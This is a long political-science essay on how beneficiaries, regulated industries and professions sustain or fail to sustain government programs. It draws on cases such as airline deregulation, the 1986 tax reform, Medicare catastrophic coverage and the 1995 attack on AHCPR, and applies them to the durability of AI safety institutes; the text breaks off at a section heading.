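# How beneficiaries, regulated industries and professions keep government programs alive, and what this means for AI safety institutes

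## How programs acquire defenders

The clientele of a government agency consists of the outside groups that benefit from its work and have reason to defend it, such as people who receive its payments, firms it regulates, and professions that use its data and standards. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some programs survive budget cuts, hostile legislation and changes of government while others, sometimes with better arguments for them, do not. The idea is also relevant to AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The United States and Britain each founded one in 2023, and both have already outlived the governments that set them up. Neither pays benefits to millions of people, and it is not obvious who would defend them or on what terms.

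The theory is based mostly on much older agencies, including a railroad commission of the 1880s and the bureau that became the US drug regulator.

### Who gains and who pays

In 1973, James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, sorted policies by whether their benefits go to a few people or many, and whether their costs fall on a few or many. His scheme began as a correction to Theodore Lowi, who had sorted policies by the kind of coercion they involve. According to Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), Wilson kept Lowi's basic idea that the substance of a policy shapes the politics around it, but found Lowi's categories too hard to tell apart. The costs and benefits need not be money. For example, a rising crime rate is a cost spread over many people, while a highway that destroys one neighborhood is a cost that falls on a few. Unemployment insurance benefits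 many people, and a television license benefits its holder.

| | Costs spread over many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, which enforces competition law | Entrepreneurial politics: the Environmental Protection Agency, which limits pollution by industry |
| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics: the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes | Interest-group politics: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, over which unions and employers fight |

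These placements are conventional. All four agencies appear in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a volume of nine agency studies that Wilson edited. DeLong reviewed it in *Models of Regulation* (1982).

According to Wilson, the beneficiaries in client politics try to keep newcomers out and price competition down, preferably without anyone noticing. Interest-group politics is more public, with two organized sides bargaining over something like a contract. Neither side wins for good, and the loser of each round goes to court or looks for allies. Entrepreneurial politics needs an advocate who can rouse the public, usually against a villain. The advocate has little reason to compromise, because doing so would spoil the moral appeal. Wilson left majoritarian politics out of his empirical work, but Gustavsson suggests that it resembles insurance, which everyone pays for and anyone may need.

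Suppose, as an example of client politics, that a program gives five firms $20 million a year each and raises the $100 million by charging 100 million taxpayers $1 each. A serious campaign in Congress, for or against the program, costs $2 million. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole defense and still come out $18 million ahead. The taxpayers could pay for the attack with two cents each and keep 98 cents, but no single taxpayer's two cents will decide the outcome, and a taxpayer who contributes nothing still gets the dollar back if the others win. Just finding out that the program exists also takes more than a dollar's worth of time. As a result, only the firms campaign. Waste makes little difference to this. If the program cost each taxpayer $3 while the firms' gains stayed the same, it would destroy $200 million of value every year, and each taxpayer would still have almost no reason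 to act.

The economist Mancur Olson made this reasoning famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Sam Peltzman later built it into a model of regulation, which Weingast summarizes in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation* (1981). In the model, producers are easier to organize than consumers and each producer has more at stake, so producers give politicians more support and collect most, but not all, of the benefits.

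Large groups sometimes organize, when membership brings something that outsiders cannot have. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) gives the example of AARP, the American lobby for older people, which attracted members by selling them health insurance. At first no public program covered the elderly, and later Medicare covered them but left gaps. Other groups cannot organize this way. The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* contrasts the National Rifle Association, which has a program, money and voters it can mobilize, with the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The people who benefit from a program that mainly prevents harm are in the same position as those future victims.

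Wilson's categories are not entirely fixed, because politics partly determines who gains and who bears the costs. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore redraws his table according to whether each side has an effective organization. Peter Schuck, whose criticism DeLong passes on, asked what happens when nobody yet knows where the costs and benefits will fall. Gustavsson pointed out that the classification also depends on the starting point. When Swedish politicians debated cutting a marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 percent, the high rate could be seen as a burden on the few, compared with no tax, or the cut as a benefit to the few, compared with the existing rate. The politicians took the second view. Defenders of programs under attack seem to do the same. They measure their loss from what they already have, and after ten years they can come to see a subsidy as a right, even if nobody missed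 it before it existed.

The typology is best taken as a first guess about who will turn up to a fight, and who will not.

### Wilson's quarrel with capture theory

In the 1970s, many economists held that regulation serves the regulated industry and usually exists because the industry asked for it. Wilson thought this was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the idea against what the agencies did, according to Contemporary Thinkers' short account of the origins of his book *The Politics of Regulation*.

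The fourfold scheme shows where that theory fails. If industries always got the regulation they wanted, the entrepreneurial box would be empty, yet Congress passed automobile safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organized manufacturers. Industry control is likely where benefits go to a few and the many who pay do not notice. In other cases, it needs a separate explanation. Wilson did not offer another general theory in its place. In a line that DeLong quotes, he wrote that one explanation for all regulatory politics would be "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease."

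Much of the book concerns the officials themselves, and this evidence fits poorly with any theory that explains everything by outside interests. Officials fear catastrophe, which means something different at each agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board feared the bankruptcy of a major airline, and the drug regulator feared a medicine that turned out to harm people. Officials fear ridicule nearly as much. The workplace safety agency suffered more from a rule on split toilet seats, and from a booklet that warned farmers about slipping on manure, than from anything important it did. Such episodes turn people against the agency who would otherwise have no opinion of it.

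Client politics describes how a policy distributes gains and costs, while capture describes what happens to a regulator's decisions, so an agency can serve a small group exactly as the law intended without being captured. Some writers use the terms interchangeably, and Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a 2010 definition by Adam Thierer that does so.

### Policies that build their own support

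So far, this report has discussed groups that existed before the policy. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider reversed that order in a 1935 study of tariffs, writing that "new policies create a new politics." Later scholars called the effect of an existing policy on later politics "policy feedback." Pierson gave the idea its standard form, in which policies affect politics by providing resources and incentives and by shaping how people interpret what government does. Each of these two mechanisms can affect officials, organized groups or the general public, which makes six routes.

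Resource effects are the easier kind to see. A program hands out benefits, and the recipients organize to keep them. Union veterans of the American Civil War became a disciplined lobby after Congress began making their pensions more generous. A policy can also strengthen an organization directly. Where governments let trade unions run the unemployment funds, as Sweden did, workers had a personal reason to join, and union membership rose and stayed high. A government may also give an outside group a role in making policy in return for information and skilled people that only the group has. Pierson points out that scholars of capture describe the same exchange.

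Small advantages matter most where few organizations exist yet. In the early 1960s, the American women's movement had little organization. A modest federal initiative, a network of state commissions, helped activists communicate and had a lasting effect on the movement. Once a group is established, starting a rival is expensive.

Sometimes a policy changes so many private decisions that reversing it becomes prohibitively costly, which Pierson calls lock-in. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions, so a switch to private savings would have made one generation of workers pay for both their parents' pensions and their own. This helped to defeat President Reagan's hopes of restructuring the system. Britain had no mature scheme of that kind because Conservative and Labour governments had alternated too often in the 1960s and 1970s for one to develop. Margaret Thatcher's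 government could therefore shift a good deal of pension provision to the private sector. The age and design of the programs partly explain why two leaders with similar aims got different results.

Interpretive effects concern what people notice and whom they credit. Pierson adopts Douglas Arnold's account, in which voters respond to a policy only if they see a result and can trace it to government action. Manufacturers know how a tariff helps their profits, but shoppers rarely blame trade policy for the prices they pay. Homeowners beside a toxic dump talk to each other, but people who lose disability payments are scattered and mostly do not. Visibility can also harm an agency. When NASA chose a crewed space shuttle over uncrewed rockets, every launch drew attention to the agency, and so did the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

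Feedback can also weaken a policy. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that policies can build their own support but sometimes provoke the coalition that attacks them. The environmental and safety laws of around 1970 applied to many industries at once, which gave executives in very different businesses a common grievance. The US Chamber of Commerce revived, and the new Business Roundtable joined it. Civil War pensions built the veterans' lobby, but middle-class reformers saw them as scandalous patronage and for decades resisted further federal social spending.

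How often this happens is unclear. Pierson conceded that most of the evidence consisted of persuasive single cases. He also doubted that a few policy types, including Wilson's, could predict political outcomes, because one policy has many features and each works differently under different institutions. A study of particular programs should therefore trace who received what and what they then did.

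### Professions and reputation

Professions often get benefits other than money from an agency. Chemists, physicians, foresters or security engineers may use its data, share its training and send it their students. Professions also influence agencies from within. DeLong reports that Wilson's contributors repeatedly found that the norms of lawyers, economists and engineers shaped how agencies carried out their tasks, and that some officials cared more about their standing among fellow professionals than within the agency.

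The fullest account of how such ties protect an agency is *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001), in which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compares three US departments between the Civil War and the 1920s. He defines autonomy as officials acting on their own wishes while politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring something else. Officials earn that deference by acquiring a reputation for doing something that politicians cannot get elsewhere, and by building ties to groups so varied that no party, class or industry controls the agency. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause 2012) defines reputation as a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of different audiences.

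Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which the Interior Department held. Joseph Cannon, soon to be Speaker of the House and perhaps the most powerful legislator in the country, had denounced the plan on the House floor as the scheme of a fraudulent bureau. Pinchot worked through scientific and professional friends, publicized his bureau's results, and built a coalition of women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade, groups that agreed on little else. In 1905 an act of Congress transferred the reserves to his department. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the act did not mention, and Congress could do little about it.

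A year later Harvey Wiley, who ran the same department's Chemistry Bureau, won the Pure Food and Drugs Act after a twenty-year campaign. More than a hundred organizations backed him, including the American Medical Association, the official chemists' association, farmers' groups and temperance campaigners. More important for durability, the same groups stayed together afterwards and, by Carpenter's account, defeated attempts to narrow the department's range of activity.

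The Interior Department shows that beneficiaries alone do not make an agency autonomous. It paid Civil War pensions to recipients in every state and every class, and the Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' organization, spoke for them. Yet the department took its orders from that organization and from Republicans in Congress, who did not respond to its own proposals for reform. It had one powerful client but no reputation, and Carpenter concludes that autonomy was "not captured but earned."

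Carpenter compares only three departments, but the comparison shows that a department could succeed without being large or having many scientists. The Department of Agriculture was among the smallest in government, and the Post Office, Carpenter's other success, had hardly any scientists. He also insists that the reputations rested on real ability. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, had ample legal authority but little analytic talent. In 1913 Congress asked it to value the railroads' assets and expected an answer within ten years, but the first crude estimates came in 1933.

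In his standard work on federal budgeting, Aaron Wildavsky advised agencies to serve a clientele and then expand it. Weingast describes the stable arrangement that often results between an agency, the congressional committee that oversees it and the interest groups it serves. The groups help reelect the committee's members, the members look after the agency's budget, and the agency looks after the groups. Weingast notes that such an agency may well appear captured from outside.

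### Protection or capture

Carpenter and the historian David Moss supply the usual definition of regulatory capture. In ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Carpenter defined it briefly as the result or process by which regulation moves consistently away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry. The formal version, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in part, covers both the text of a law and its application. It requires that the industry bring the result about by its own intent and action, so a rule that merely happens to suit a firm does not qualify. The "public interest" is hard to define, and Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld.

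The idea has two classic sources. Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions start out vigorous but come to favor the industries they regulate as they age and public attention moves on. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, went further in 1971, arguing that industries seek regulation from the start because it can keep competitors out and prices up. Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, concludes that citizens' needs play no part in such a theory.

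Bernstein relied on an 1892 letter that nearly every later writer on capture has quoted. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Because the courts had cut back the commission's powers, Olney wrote, its supervision was almost entirely nominal, yet it satisfied the public demand for supervision and would shield the railroads from harsher laws. The wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Carpenter and Moss (2014) caution in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter proves only what one interested lawyer predicted, not that the commission went on to favor the railroads.

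Industry support for regulation is hard to interpret. If the railroads had followed the advice in public, they would have looked like defenders of regulation, and in one sense they would have been. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier against new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last through inertia, because American institutions offer many points at which a change can be blocked, or because the public likes it. The firms' silence is consistent with both explanations, and under either one the limit on workers' exposure to dust stayed in force.

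Industry support alone is therefore weak evidence that an agency has been captured. The evidence is stronger if the industry sought a change in what the agency does, and the agency made that change even though it departs from its legal purpose.

### What support can save

Olney's letter also shows that an agency can survive while its powers shrink to almost nothing, so survival alone doesn't make a program durable. Durability has four parts, and an agency can lose any of them separately.

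A program's survival has four parts: existence, budget, mandate and independence. Existence means that the office stays open under some name. Budget is the money to do the work. The Reclamation Service, which irrigated western land, stayed open after squandering its funds, but Carpenter records that Congress then put all its projects under outside review and tight spending control. Mandate means the tasks and powers that the law or the government assigns. The Interior Department lost part of its mandate in 1905, when the forests went to Pinchot, but it remained a department. Independence is the freedom to reach findings and decisions that supporters, regulated firms or politicians dislike. The pension administration stayed open with a large budget and a clear mandate, but it had very little independence. Its defenders were strong enough both to protect the payments and to run the office,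 which suggests that protecting one part may sometimes weaken another.

An AI safety institute tests advanced AI models, often before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or evading human control. It also tries to defeat developers' safeguards, works on better methods of measurement, publishes guidance and compares results with similar bodies abroad. The US institute sits in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and does not regulate. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's counterpart has been called the AI Security Institute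 since 2025. Both started without the power to license a model or stop its release, and depended on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to give their testers access. The companies that the institutes test therefore provide this access and might also defend the institutes.

The history suggests asking the same questions about an AI safety institute as about a forestry bureau or a pension office. Who gained from the program, and what would they have lost if it ended? Did they act when it was attacked, or did they only have reason to? What did their support save: the agency's existence, budget, mandate or independence? And what did the agency or the public lose by having that support?

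## Airline deregulation, tax reform and catastrophic health coverage: which reforms lasted

Reforms that take a privilege from an organized group to benefit the general public are a hard case for the theory, because the people who gain have little reason to organize. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six such reforms, in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, health coverage for older people and government purchasing. Of these, airline deregulation is still in force. The 1986 tax reform remained law, but Congress added many new exceptions to the tax code. Congress repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, after little more than a year.

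### Airline deregulation

The Civil Aeronautics Board, the usual example of client politics, controlled interstate routes and fares for four decades to the benefit of the established airlines. By the early 1970s it refused even to process applications from companies that wanted to enter the business, according to *What Makes Reform Happen?*, an article in the AEI Journal on Government and Society. It denied consumer interests standing in its proceedings and tried to get airlines to agree to cut service where they competed, so that all of them would earn more.

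The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed federal controls on fares and routes and provided for the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had administered them. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), count such dismantling as the most robust kind of institutional change. More often, Congress adds new rules to old ones and keeps the old agencies. With the board gone, an airline that wanted its protected routes back would have had to persuade Congress to create a new regulator, over the objections of competitors that were doing well without one.

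By then those competitors had used their freedom to choose routes to build hub-and-spoke networks, which bring passengers from many cities to one airport and send them on from there. An airline that flies from its hub to ten other cities operates ten routes but can sell tickets between 55 pairs of cities, and an eleventh route adds eleven more pairs. A regulator that awarded routes one at a time could ruin such a network by withholding a few of them. A Cato Institute article also credits deregulation with new computer systems for reservations and pricing, and gives an estimate of roughly 80,000 fare changes a day, which is more than any board could have approved.

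*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, while new airlines appeared that owed their existence to deregulation. The older carriers had the most reason to want the Civil Aeronautics Board back, but bankruptcy left them the least able to campaign for it.

The success of new airlines seems to have mattered less. A former deregulator, writing in The American Prospect (1992), recalled putting everything into an airline, Air America, in the mid-1980s. It sold very cheap flights to Hawaii and Las Vegas, but it failed because, even with efficient aircraft, it could not compete with the established carriers. The writer thought people who had been so sure of the opportunities for new airlines should show a little humility. Deregulation disappointed some of its advocates but lasted, presumably because the big airlines that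 survived had adapted to it.

Complaints about airline deregulation continued. The economist Clifford Winston describes how Representative John Conyers of Detroit questioned the whole policy because fares at the local airport seemed too high. By then the idea had spread abroad. Borenstein and Rose, in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014), describe the American reform as the start of a worldwide movement.

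Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, quotes Patashnik's explanation that deregulation "destroyed the structural underpinnings of the old policy subsystem." On this account, deregulation lasted more because its opponents' coalition collapsed than because its beneficiaries campaigned for it, and passengers, who gained most, had little to do with its survival.

### The Tax Reform Act

The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which policy experts applauded, overhauled the whole income tax. Congress withdrew tax breaks that served particular industries and investors, and used the revenue to lower rates for taxpayers generally. The top rate on personal income fell from 50 to 28 percent. Businesses lost the investment tax credit, and investors lost many of the tax shelters that had let them deduct paper losses on real estate from their other income.

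In 2005 a presidential panel reported that Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code since the 1986 reform, an average of more than two a day. Kamarck writes that many of them hindered or reversed parts of the 1986 law. Congress weakened the reform without repealing it. Each new tax break was a small success for whoever had asked for it, and no single one seemed to endanger the reform.

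Patashnik and Zelizer point out that Congress kept its old rules for passing tax bills and set up no new budget institutions or limits on campaign money that might have protected the tax reform from lobbying. After his election in 1988, President George H. W. Bush pushed for new corporate tax breaks, even though he had been vice president when the reform passed.

It is also hard to think of anyone who would have lost an investment if the tax reform eroded. Airlines had to rebuild their networks to profit from deregulation, but taxpayers could benefit from a lower rate without changing anything. Taxpayers also had little reason to fight a tax credit for some other industry, and a company could even ask for its old tax break back while keeping the lower rate.

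### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 promised to protect older people from very large medical bills and to cover prescription drugs. President Reagan agreed to it on condition that older people pay for it themselves. A higher premium for the voluntary part of Medicare paid for a third of the cost. Better-off older people paid the rest through a charge that rose with their income tax, up to an extra $800 for the richest. The bill passed overwhelmingly, and its supporters did not expect the revolt that followed.

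In explaining the revolt, Patashnik and Zelizer stress misinformation. Opponents claimed that every older person would owe the full $800, when only a fraction would, and support fell even among poorer people, who stood to gain the most. The false claim explains why poorer people turned against the program, but not why the wealthy, who did owe the money, were angry. Kamarck says the wealthy objected to paying for coverage they already had. Patashnik and Zelizer note that the insurance was worth more than $800, but that is true only for someone without insurance. It might be worth almost nothing to a retired manager with a good policy from a former employer.

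Another reason, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, is that premiums began immediately and some of the benefits came later. So when Congress reconsidered the law, people were already paying for it, but few would yet miss it. Congress repealed the law in 1989 by large margins. When Congress added a drug benefit to Medicare in 2003, it made participation voluntary.

### What the reforms that lasted had in common

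Patashnik draws two conditions for lasting reform from cases like these. The first is that, after enactment, people and firms spend money or reorganize their work because they expect the reform to stay. The second is that the old coalition of interest groups and politicians breaks up because its members have gone out of business, changed sides or fallen out with one another. In a 2021 podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik explained that both make it harder or less attractive for later politicians to change course, even if they would have preferred a different policy.

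The two conditions can combine in four ways:

| | Little investment after enactment | Heavy investment after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| **Old alliances intact** | The reform is exposed to repeal, or to the gradual return of what it removed | The reform may hold, because reversing it would waste what people have spent |
| **Old alliances broken up** | The reform has few organized enemies but also few friends, and may wear away | The reform changes the politics around it, and few people want to go back |

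Airline deregulation belongs in the bottom right corner. Catastrophic coverage belongs in the top left, because nobody had yet made plans that depended on the new benefits, and the people who had to pay were already in a good position to protest. The tax reform seems to belong there too, because the committees and lobbyists who had traded in tax breaks before 1986 kept doing so afterwards. It ended more slowly, perhaps because no group of voters received a bill they could blame on it.

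Changes to government purchasing in the 1990s lasted only in part. They abolished a forum where losing bidders for information technology contracts could protest, and gave technology companies that were new to government work a reason to support the reform. But the older interest groups remained, and members of Congress could still win attention by exposing a scandal. Officials kept the payment cards that let them buy ordinary goods without collecting three bids, but on the whole they did not become more willing to take risks, which was the larger aim. Patashnik judges the results mixed, and Kelman, who led the reforms, agrees.

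Trading in permits for the pollution that causes acid rain fits this pattern less well. According to an explanation that Kamarck quotes, it survived because the original political bargain held "long after its enacting coalition left the political stage." A reform can evidently last, then, without breaking up existing alliances. Luck also matters. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies with support from both parties, but farm prices then dropped, and by 2002 substantial subsidies were back.

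Six cases are too few to separate the effect of Patashnik's conditions from that of other differences between the reforms. For example, Congress could undo the tax reform by adding another paragraph to the next tax bill, but to undo airline deregulation it would have had to pass a major law and staff a new agency. The airlines might have escaped new regulation for that reason alone, even if none of them had built a hub. The theory is also of limited use for prediction, because it is much easier to tell that a coalition has broken up for good after the reform has survived than at the time.

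### Why support often fails to appear

Researchers know more about policies that built support than about policies that did not, because they have mostly studied the successes. Patashnik and Zelizer tried to correct this by collecting explanations of failure from earlier research. They did not test these explanations, so their article identifies plausible causes but does not show how often each one operates.

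Some laws spread their benefits too thinly. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to test whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty in about a dozen distressed cities. Members of Congress wanted something for their own districts, and by the time the law passed, 227 districts were eligible for the same total funding. An even split would have given each place about 5 percent of the intended amount. No city cared enough to fight for the program, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later.

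Other laws deliver their benefits too late, as the catastrophic coverage law did. Social Security had the same defect at first. Workers began paying the tax in 1937, but under the original 1935 law they would have received no pensions until 1942. Meanwhile, a separate program of aid to the elderly poor paid out at once and became more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended coverage to surviving dependents, and in 1950 it expanded the program again. Friendly legislators repaired Social Security before its opponents could exploit its weakness, but Congress did not repair catastrophic coverage in the same way.

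A program can also lose its reason to exist. From 1933, the Civilian Conservation Corps gave jobs to unemployed young people under short-term arrangements. Politicians saw no further need for it once the Second World War had moved these people into the army and factories. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the bank regulation law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to make a similar argument once memories of the crisis had faded.

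Wide support at passage makes a law only a little more likely to last. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that later Congresses are more likely to amend a law if many members voted against it. Patashnik described on the podcast a book on repeals by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which found that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to be repealed than laws passed with votes from both, even when the total number of votes is the same. But the catastrophic coverage law passed overwhelmingly, and Congress repealed it within a year and a half.

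Policies that benefit everyone a little rarely get organized support from their direct beneficiaries. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that when such a policy lasts, it is usually because Congress has changed an institution in its favor, as it did by closing the airline board, or because people who earn a living providing the service want to keep doing so. The public may therefore have to rely on people who defend these policies for reasons different from its own.

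### People who organize against a policy

Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about the opponents. In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) explains that backlash requires a motive, usually a real or threatened loss, as well as the means to organize and an opportunity to influence someone in power. Opponents in the United States have many opportunities, because a group that fails in one place can try another court, committee or state. In 1988, the new charge gave older people a motive, and they had the organization and the votes to make Congress listen.

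To see how common backlash is, Patashnik coded *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned it. The number of episodes grew after the 1970s, and the 2010s were the most intense decade since the 1960s. Most episodes with a clear political direction were conservative, and conservative backlash increased when Congress passed more liberal laws. Patashnik attributes part of the growth to the widening gap between the parties. These counts are rough, since reporters may simply have come to use the word more often. The case studies allow a comparison between policies that provoked backlash and some that did not, such as the bailout of savings and loan associations.

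SoRelle mainly objects that the definition is too broad. Older theories already predicted that interest groups would fight to keep their money, so calling this backlash adds little. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for conflicts over lost status. In North Carolina, for example, the people who campaigned against legal protection for transgender people stood to lose no money or benefits. Under that definition, the revolt of 1988 would probably count as ordinary politics.

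Patashnik had earlier recommended eight ways to prevent backlash, and the catastrophic coverage law went against at least two of them. He advised relying more on taxes that people hardly notice, but the law imposed a highly visible new charge. He also advised waiting until a program is well established before making richer people pay more for it, but the law made them pay more from the first day. Hidden taxes are an uncomfortable remedy, though, because voters cannot object to costs they do not see. On the podcast, Patashnik said that whether a program solves a problem matters more than avoiding backlash.

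### How long programs usually last

Quick repeals are unusual in larger samples. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a federal spending program has a 1 percent chance of termination in each of its first ten years, and that the risk slowly declines after that. The risk is higher when the party balance in Congress has changed since the program began. According to Patashnik's summary on the podcast, 4 to 5 percent of young programs change substantially or end each year, and about 15 percent end within twenty years. Over a decade, the 1 percent annual rate implies about a 10 percent chance of termination, while the 4 to 5 percent rate implies a 34 to 40 percent chance that a program ends or changes substantially. A young program is more likely to lose part of its budget or mandate than to close.

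How a program is funded also affects how long it lasts. Stuart Kasdin, in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, compared three kinds of federal program. Congress votes every year on discretionary spending, which makes up about 30 percent of the budget. Mandatory spending, about 62 percent, goes to everyone who qualifies under permanent law, as with Social Security and Medicare. Tax expenditures are credits and deductions that reward a particular activity, such as buying an electric car. Kasdin found that discretionary programs had the shortest lives and that a dedicated source of income helped programs last. Grants, health programs, income support and science programs were more likely to end than other types, which surprised Kasdin because sick people and scientists need to plan ahead. NIST and other research bodies that depend on annual appropriations have both discretionary funding and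 a scientific purpose, which Kasdin linked to shorter lives.

Part of the explanation must be that when Congress does nothing, a discretionary program runs out of money, while a mandatory one keeps paying until its opponents assemble a majority to stop it. This would protect even a program with no supporters, so it differs from the mechanisms Patashnik describes. In practice, its effect is hard to separate from theirs, because Congress may give permanent funding to the programs whose beneficiaries are already strong. Permanent law did not save catastrophic coverage, but Kasdin's result does help explain the fate of the tax reform, because every tax break that Congress added after 1986 belonged to one of the long-lived kinds of program.

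The ranking fits poorly with the view that people defend what they can see. Annual spending gives politicians the best chance to claim credit publicly, and the tax code gives them the least. But a firm with a tax break knows it has one, and benefits if nobody else is paying attention. Kasdin does not regard durability as good in itself, because a government that has already committed most of its money cannot easily end a program that fails or respond to a new need.

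### Policies that last without defenders

A study of close referendums raises the possibility that most lasting policies need no defenders. It follows more than 800 state policies that Americans have voted on since 1900, all decided by less than 2.5 percentage points. A measure that got 50.5 percent of the vote was hardly more popular than one that got 49.5 percent, so if the winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing is probably the reason.

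After a hundred years, just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters of failed measures tried again and won. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. The study found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built their own support. Instead, attention moved elsewhere after the vote. Measures that directly affected more people, or that had received more news coverage, were less persistent.

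This is a serious problem for a broad version of the feedback theory, in which policies survive because they win supporters. It is less of a problem for Patashnik, who studied reforms that had taken something from organized groups. An ordinary policy is safe when attention fades because nobody bothers to attack it. Fading attention put the tax reform in danger, because taxpayers stopped watching while the industries that had lost their tax breaks did not. The study also counts a policy as in place if some version of it remains, so it might well have recorded the 1986 reform as a survivor. On taxes and in Congress, where the two sides can bargain over details, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and the original vote made less difference.

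A policy that nobody has attacked can look stronger than it is. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set up an expert committee to advise on cutting emissions, and for years other countries copied it. *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025) argues that the political consensus on climate had been protecting the act, whereas some commentators had thought the act was holding the consensus together. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. Reform UK had already said it would scrap the act's target of net zero emissions, and the two parties together had 48 percent in the polls.

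The same article finds few groups with a strong reason to defend the act. Some towns have gained visible jobs from offshore wind, but most of the work is making existing jobs greener. Trade unions support the transition in principle but point out that the new jobs are less unionized and have worse conditions than the old ones. Households are still paying for the subsidies of the 2000s and 2010s through their electricity bills, and large savings may not arrive until the 2030s. The economist Adam Posen, whom the article quotes, has made a similar argument about central banks. He argues that central banks can make decisions that anger politicians only while enough people outside government want stable prices, because politicians can change the law that makes a central bank independent.

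## Two expert agencies attacked in 1995: health research and technology assessment

Two small US agencies that came under attack in 1995 had no power comparable to a central bank's control over interest rates. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) paid for studies of which medical treatments work, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote reports on science and technology for Congress. Like most AI safety institutes, they produced expert findings and regulated nobody. Spine surgeons campaigned to abolish AHCPR, but it survived with about four-fifths of its budget. Congress closed OTA, even though it cost a seventh as much and no industry seems to have campaigned against it.

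### The back pain guideline

Congress created AHCPR in 1989 with support from both parties. Researchers had found that doctors in different parts of the country gave very different amounts of treatment, and nobody knew whether some patients were getting too much or others too little. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians backed the agency. Three former members of Congress who had helped to found it told this history in an article that Senator Tom Daschle placed in the Congressional Record (1995). They saw it as a strength that the agency could not regulate medicine, pay for treatment or run a health program, because this left it without conflicts of interest.

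By 1995 AHCPR had released 16 guidelines for doctors and patients and was funding 15 research teams on conditions that doctors treated in conflicting ways. The team on low back pain reviewed the published research on spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together. It found no evidence to support the operation and found that complications were common. An expert panel then wrote a guideline on acute back pain, which the agency released in December 1994. The panel saw little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised patients to try other options first. According to Dynamic Chiropractic, a trade newspaper, the panel cited documented cases of patients who had undergone as many as 20 spine operations.

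Surgeons did not have to follow the guideline. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* quotes the journalist Shannon Brownlee as saying they feared that Medicare might start paying for some back operations only in clinical trials, and might stop paying altogether if the trials went badly. Private insurers would probably follow. Americans spent more than $20 billion on direct medical care for low back pain in 1990, over a hundred times AHCPR's annual budget.

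The main account of what followed is *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), a history in *Health Affairs* that The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes at length. In 1994, a committee of the North American Spine Society attacked the research review in a letter to the journal *Spine*. The committee criticized the methods, worried that insurers or regulators would use the conclusions to limit fusions, and accused the agency of wasting public money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Virginia, then set up the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organized letters to Congress. One of his patients worked for Representative Henry Bonilla, who became one of three House members leading the effort to end the agency's funding. Sofamor Danek, a spinal implant maker, went to court to block the guideline.

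### Why the finding made enemies first

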